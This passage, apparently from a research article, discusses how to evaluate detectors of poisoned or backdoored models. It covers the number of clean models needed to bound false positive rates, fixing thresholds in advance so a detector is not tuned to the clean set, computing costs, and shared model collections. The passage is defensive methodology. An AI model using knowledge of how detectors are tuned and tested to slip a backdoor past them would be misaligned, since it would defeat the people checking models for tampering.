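| State how many true and false alarms to expect at a realistic rate of poisoning | Inferred |

The figure of 300 is a compromise. If a detector flags none of 300 clean models, we can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below 1%. That could still mean about 100 false alarms in the repository of 10,000, but it is a much tighter limit than 30 models can give. The 300 should also resemble the models the detector will be used on, since a large collection of nearly identical clean models would be weak evidence of how it performs on a varied repository.

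Researchers should fix thresholds in advance because they can otherwise easily adjust a detector until it stops flagging the clean models they have. Sun and colleagues adjusted their rules after false alarms, which is a normal way to develop a method, but the final false positive rate should be measured on models not used to develop the method.

The main practical objection is the computing time required. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of it for their experiments, and several defences failed to finish on the largest dataset. They suggest that researchers maintain a public list of baseline results so that each group doesn't have to repeat the same work. A shared collection of models would also reduce repeated work, and Hughes and colleagues have already released theirs. For attacks without a trigger, the most useful addition would be a large set of matched clean models, with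 some kept private so that nobody can tune a detector to them.
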